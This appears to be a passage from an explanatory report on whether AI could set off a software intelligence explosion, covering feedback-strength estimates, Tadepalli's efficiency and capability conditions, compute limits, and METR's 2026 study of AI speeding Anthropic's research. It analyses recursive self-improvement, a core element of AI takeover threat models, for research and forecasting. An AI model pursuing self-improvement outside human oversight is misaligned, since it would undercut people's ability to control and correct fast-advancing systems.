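The contrast is smaller if researchers working in parallel duplicate much of one another's work. Suppose doubling research effort makes discovery only 41% faster, but r is still 1 because improvements do not get harder to find as quickly. Crossing the region then takes about 20 months at 9% per point and 12 months at 30%. At 30%, the final pace is only about twice the original.

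The formula also assumes that each software improvement speeds up research immediately, but a developer usually has to train a new system first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time one pass through the loop takes the generation time. Growth can approach infinity within a finite time only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. If a developer needs four months to produce each new system, only two new systems arrive during a nine-month crossing, so the smooth curve in the example overstates how quickly the gains could compound.

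Bursts could also end because AI helps with only some parts of its own development. Suppose two processes each use half of a developer's compute, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing. Total efficiency doubles, but it can improve no further until somebody improves the second process. In another example, from Cunningham and colleagues, a program already uses a chip at 50% of its potential, so no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as efficient. They expect the largest early gains where a computer can easily check the result, such as in making models cheaper to run. Better designs for the models themselves take longer to test.

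In practice, compute would also grow, because better systems earn money that pays for more chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a doubling of revenue, enough to pay for another doubling of compute. This loop would have a strength of about 1 even if AI did no research. But revenue also grows for reasons other than capability, and chip factories and data centres take years to build. This suggests that profits could keep progress going, but more slowly than a loop that runs entirely through software.

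### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli finds that, as AI takes over more research tasks, growth eventually slows down unless two kinds of progress are both fast enough. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks, because they limit how fast research can go. Software also has to get more research labour from each chip, because a fixed number of chips would otherwise have to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

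Tadepalli measures efficiency and capability gains as returns to cumulative research effort. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI research labour per chip doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human work doubles for the same increase in effort. A software intelligence explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates the value for efficiency by comparing two growth rates, as Cunningham and colleagues did for r. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at leading developers about 2.4-fold. The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

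The estimate for capability starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to compute. To convert longer horizons into automated work, the paper assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Human completion times for 96 of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

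This conversion depends heavily on a few long tasks, since only 15 of the 96 took people more than four hours. When Tadepalli fits the same curve to all tasks above one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. With the other inputs unchanged, the capability returns fall to about 1.4, which is still above 1 but by a much smaller margin.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges are meant to cover the published estimates and the data are too noisy to support a precise figure. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of simulations, which is a more reliable result.

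Existing estimates also disagree more about efficiency than about any other input. A rate of improvement inferred from the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test would put the efficiency returns at about 1.4. Another estimate is that software improved efficiency about 7,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. This combines a factor of about 2,700 from changes whose benefit depends on the amount of training compute with a factor of 2.6 from changes that would have helped at any scale. Using only the 2.6-fold gain would put the efficiency returns at about 0.1.

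This matters because a software intelligence explosion has to happen with fixed compute. If the best new algorithms help only when developers also train larger models, even brilliant AI researchers could run out of useful improvements. But past researchers may have found so many algorithms of this kind because they expected compute to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that with fixed compute, those researchers would have had more reason to look for improvements that don't require larger models.

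### What steep returns would change

Tadepalli's model treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task, so an AI that does a task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a much lower cost. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as a more efficient one. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which is central to the AI Futures model.

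If small gains in intelligence near expert level made AI research labour much more valuable, they would raise the efficiency returns, which are usually the weaker ones. Most efficiency estimates leave out this effect because they measure how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed score falls, not the benefit of doing a task better than before. Suppose better judgement from improved software made each unit of AI labour 50% more valuable every year, in addition to the falling costs. The efficiency returns would then rise from 1.07 to about 1.5, and the condition would no longer be borderline.

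Tadepalli's results look more favourable to an explosion than the feedback strength of 0.59, but the two papers measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI adds to research today, when people still do much of the work, while Tadepalli calculates the long-run outcome as the human share of tasks keeps shrinking. Progress with fixed inputs could therefore slow now and still accelerate later. A shortage of compute for experiments could also weaken the feedback well before then.

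### Evidence from inside AI companies

The most direct evidence comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, published in November 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

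This is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but a faster pace does not mean the feedback is above 1. That condition concerns progress with fixed compute and staff, and Anthropic's compute and staff have kept growing. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Under its definition, recursive self-improvement requires each system to help build a successor that can make comparable improvements with less work. Progress can speed up even when improvements take more work, if developers add enough people and machines.

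We can use METR's figures for a rough check on how much one more point of capability speeds up software progress. Suppose Anthropic's models had been gaining 15 points a year, half from compute and half from software, and then gained 28 in a year. If compute still provided 7.5 of those points, software provided about 21. If AI caused 80% of the increase in pace, software would have provided only about 10 points without it. AI would therefore have roughly doubled the pace of software progress while capability rose by 28 points, which is a speedup of about 2.5% per point.

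That is an average for the year, and AI's contribution was probably larger by the end. If AI had quadrupled the pace of software progress by then, the figure would be about 5% per point. If research effort has to quadruple to double the pace of software progress, because some work is duplicated, the figure doubles again to about 10%. All of these figures are below 15%, but they are still averages, so the newest models could be adding more.

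METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks with results that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card (a technical report on a model) had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, so the increase reflects a change in the data as well as any change in pace.

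Outsiders can't check most of this. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic removed the evidence METR had found most useful shortly before the company's stock market debut. Anthropic had a financial reason to make its progress look fast, although METR accepts no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which suggests that the company was not consistently exaggerating it.

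In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If all research had become 12 times as productive, overall progress would probably have more than doubled.

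METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop capabilities from advancing over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings. He said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

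### Which research tasks AI can do

Anthropic also measures automation task by task. Favaro and Wright, in *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development inside Frontier Labs* (2026), divide the company's work on models into 378 categories and weight each by the staff time it takes. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It published only totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks Claude led.

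The increase is rapid, but people still supervise the tasks that AI leads. Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but completed none of it autonomously. A laboratory could therefore use AI on almost every task and still be limited by how fast people work.

By Naam's account of OpenAI's data, the company's models succeeded without human intervention in only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was also about 15 minutes. METR estimated that length at three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's own coding tasks. The tasks and models differ, so the twelvefold gap is not a precise measure of how much harder real research is. But an AI that fails one short task in seven would need frequent checking during a research project.

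Some evidence suggests that AI models' research judgement is improving too. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with Claude's. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, while Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If these comparisons work like chess games, the increase corresponds to about 100 Elo points. The comparisons don't measure how much faster research becomes when a developer follows the better advice, and the feedback calculation still lacks that number.

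AI has done better in studies of research ideas than in studies of whole projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues (2025) in which AI-generated research ideas received high ratings compared with human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in both taste and execution in four attempts at autonomous research. Four attempts are too few to estimate how often such projects fail, and newer models may do better. AI may take over most of the labour in research before its judgement is good enough for it to run a project alone. If judgement is among the last tasks left to people, a modest improvement in it could speed up research far more than the same improvement in coding.
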